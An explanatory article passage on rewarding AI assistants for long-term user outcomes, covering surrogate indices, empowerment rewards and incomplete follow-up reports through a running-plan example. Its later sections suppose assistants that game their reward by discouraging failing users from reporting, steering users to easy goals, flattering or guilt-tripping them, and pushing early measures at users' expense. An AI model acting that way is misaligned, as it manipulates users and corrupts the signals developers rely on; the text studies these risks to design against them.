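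At the end, the developer adds the remaining 0.45 points if Hanna succeeds or subtracts 0.55 if she fails. The total then equals the actual outcome minus the initial 40%, regardless of the number of messages, so the assistant can't earn more by dragging out the conversation. This also limits the harm from a bad value model, because its mistakes cancel out by the end, unless the developer trains on the predictions alone instead of waiting for the outcome.

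Anderson and colleagues also describe two options that require different amounts of resources. The first, which takes fewer resources, is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another perspective, but someone has to check that these features predict better outcomes. With more resources, the developer can collect outcomes over time and compare whole conversations, preferring those that people regretted less.

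### Predicting the outcome from early signs

Many online companies use a surrogate index to estimate a long-term effect before it has happened. The index combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. For Hanna, the short-term measures might be her runs in the first two weeks and whether she changed her plan after missing one.

The developer first uses old data to estimate the average long-term outcome *Y* for people with given short-term measures *S* and given characteristics *X*, such as age and fitness:

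*μ*(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*].

In a new two-week experiment, the developer calculates *μ* for every participant and compares the group averages. The difference is the predicted long-term effect. *μ* could also serve as a reward in training. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method, all of which could fail for plans.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail |
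|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | The groups in the new experiment don't differ in other ways that matter | Users choose which kind of help they get |
| Surrogacy | The kind of help affects the final outcome only through the early measures | People who built their own plan cope better with a business trip in week three, which two weeks of data can't show |
| Comparability | The early measures predict the outcome in the new data as they did in the old | The old users started in spring, and the new ones start in November |

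Differences in free time could also lead the developer to overestimate an assistant's effect. People with free evenings run more in the first two weeks and are more likely to be running after eight weeks. Suppose that in the old data, each extra early run was associated with a 10-point higher chance of reaching five kilometres. If a new version of the assistant adds half a run on average, the index predicts a gain of 5 points. But if half of the old pattern was due to free time, the true gain is only 2.5 points.

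In the worst case, the short-term measure improves while the long-term outcome gets worse, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected 26 experts' experience with such problems at online platforms and universities. The experts thought complete reversals were rare but knew of some. When Facebook turned off some of its ranking rules against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, these users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

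Surrogates have otherwise done fairly well with real customers. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix and concluded that the gain from running more short tests outweighed the loss of reliability. Sigerson and colleagues report that Netflix would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of the tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month of data, an index gave much the same estimates as actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, without an index, did not detectably improve on existing practice.

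These results may not carry over well to assistants. The companies wanted to predict revenue or continued use, and someone who watches a lot this week will probably watch next month. Continued use of an assistant is an ambiguous sign. Hanna might stop opening the app because she has given up, or because she runs with Aylin every Saturday and no longer needs it. A surrogate index for assistants has to predict whether users achieved what they wanted, so the developer first needs follow-up reports on whether they did.

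### Rewarding what users can do

Another approach rewards the assistant for leaving people in control of what happens next, without asking what they want or how things turned out. Researchers call this control empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to an assistant that suggests computer code while someone is typing. They define empowerment as the mutual information between a person's next action and the future text, given the text so far:

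*I*(next action; future text | text so far).

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. A standard closing line reveals little about where a program is going compared with the programmer's decision about what it should do next. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the person.

The training method estimates predictability with a language model. It takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point, and looks at the words that came next. It then finds the longest continuation that the model considers likely enough:

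*i*\* = the largest *i* for which −log P(next *i* words | text so far) < *η*,

where *η* is a threshold that the developer sets. The assistant learns to write those *i*\* words and then stop. Applied to a running plan, the next three words might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.65 together. If the next word is the day of the run, with a probability of 0.3, the total falls to 0.19. With a cut-off of 0.5, the assistant would stop just before the day and let Hanna fill it in.

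In simulations, a programmer (played by another language model) solved nearly three times as many problems with this assistant as with one trained only to continue the same programs. In a test with 18 people, 14 said they would enjoy using it more than an ordinary assistant. Participants also accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Deletions are a simple delayed measure because they show that someone has changed their mind. But participants spent only 15 minutes with each assistant, and their stated preference is itself a form of immediate approval.

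The method might also go wrong with plans, because a predictable choice can still be the user's to make. Many running schedules use Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so a language model could assign "Wednesday" such a high probability after "Monday" that the assistant fills it in. This is the mistake that spoils Hanna's schedule. To avoid it, the model would have to predict what Hanna would write, and it would need information about her week to do that.

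A developer could instead measure what users become able to do, for example by checking whether Hanna can rearrange her plan without help in week three. That would suit the student who wants to get better at planning, but not Hanna, who only wants to run. Sharma and colleagues similarly point out that losing the ability to steer by the stars does not disempower people who rely on satellite navigation.

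### Late, missing and flattering reports

Any reward based on later outcomes has little data to draw on. If 5% of users agree to follow-ups and 40% of those answer, a million requests for plans produce 20,000 reports, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time they arrive. Anderson and colleagues warn that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Value models and surrogate indices can help developers learn more from a small number of reports, provided the models and indices stay simple. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a company that wants to learn an index from experiments alone needs at least as many long-term experiments as the index has components, so two or three early measures are more realistic than twenty.

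It is also hard to credit one conversation with a result. Hanna may succeed because of mild weather or because Aylin rings her bell every Saturday. If a better reply raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a success is only 1.1 times as likely after the better reply as after the worse one, so a single case is almost no evidence of which reply was better. Random assignment solves this on average, but users also come back for more advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with the AI were mainly due to repeated use, not personalisation. A developer should therefore keep each user on the same version for the whole eight weeks and reward the series of conversations together.

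Users who don't report back cause more trouble in training than in a trial, because the assistant can learn to exploit the missing reports. Suppose 40 of 100 users succeed. If everyone reports, the measured success rate is 40%. If half of the 60 who failed stay silent, it rises to 40 ÷ 70, or 57%, even though no more users succeeded. An assistant that makes failing users too embarrassed to answer would earn a higher reward. Counting silence as failure removes that incentive but could reward the assistant for pestering people to answer. A safer remedy is to choose a random sample of users at the start, pay them to report whatever happens, and have someone other than the assistant contact them.

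Follow-ups also require the developer to link a conversation to what happens later in a person's life, which many people would reasonably dislike. Anderson and colleagues propose that developers collect as little data as possible, and only from people who have agreed to it. A three-point progress score reveals much less than a map of Hanna's runs. But people who agree to share such data may differ from everyone else, so the developer should check in a separate paid study whether the reward also works for people who would normally decline.

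An assistant could also raise its score by steering people to easy goals. If it is rewarded for Hanna's progress towards her goal, the quickest way to earn the reward is to persuade her that one kilometre is enough. The developer can prevent this by recording her goal before the conversation and measuring her progress against it. But one kilometre might be a sensible goal after a knee operation, so someone other than the assistant should be able to approve a change.

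Flattery can affect a user's report eight weeks later as well as an immediate rating. Someone who has grown fond of an assistant may describe two runs as good progress. The developer could detect this by comparing a random sample of reports with data from running watches, then correct the reward for versions of the assistant whose users exaggerate. But these records don't reveal every kind of manipulation. An assistant that made Hanna feel guilty about each missed run might get her to run more often, and the extra runs on her watch would count as success. Anderson and colleagues therefore want developers to set explicit limits on manipulation alongside the reward. They also want users to choose whether the assistant simply does what they ask, thinks with them or challenges them, and to be able to overrule it.

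The same problem arises whenever an assistant learns which measure is rewarded. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues discussed a case where use of a service after 7 days predicts use after 60 days. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, 7-day use rises but no longer predicts 60-day use as it did. An assistant rewarded for runs in the first two weeks could likewise push Hanna to run every day, leading to an injury in week three. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies need to run at least some long-term experiments to check their surrogate measures. A developer could keep the eight-week results of a random group of users out of training. If the reward keeps rising while those users run no more than before, the assistant has probably learned to raise the score without helping anyone, and the developer should change the reward before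 continuing training.
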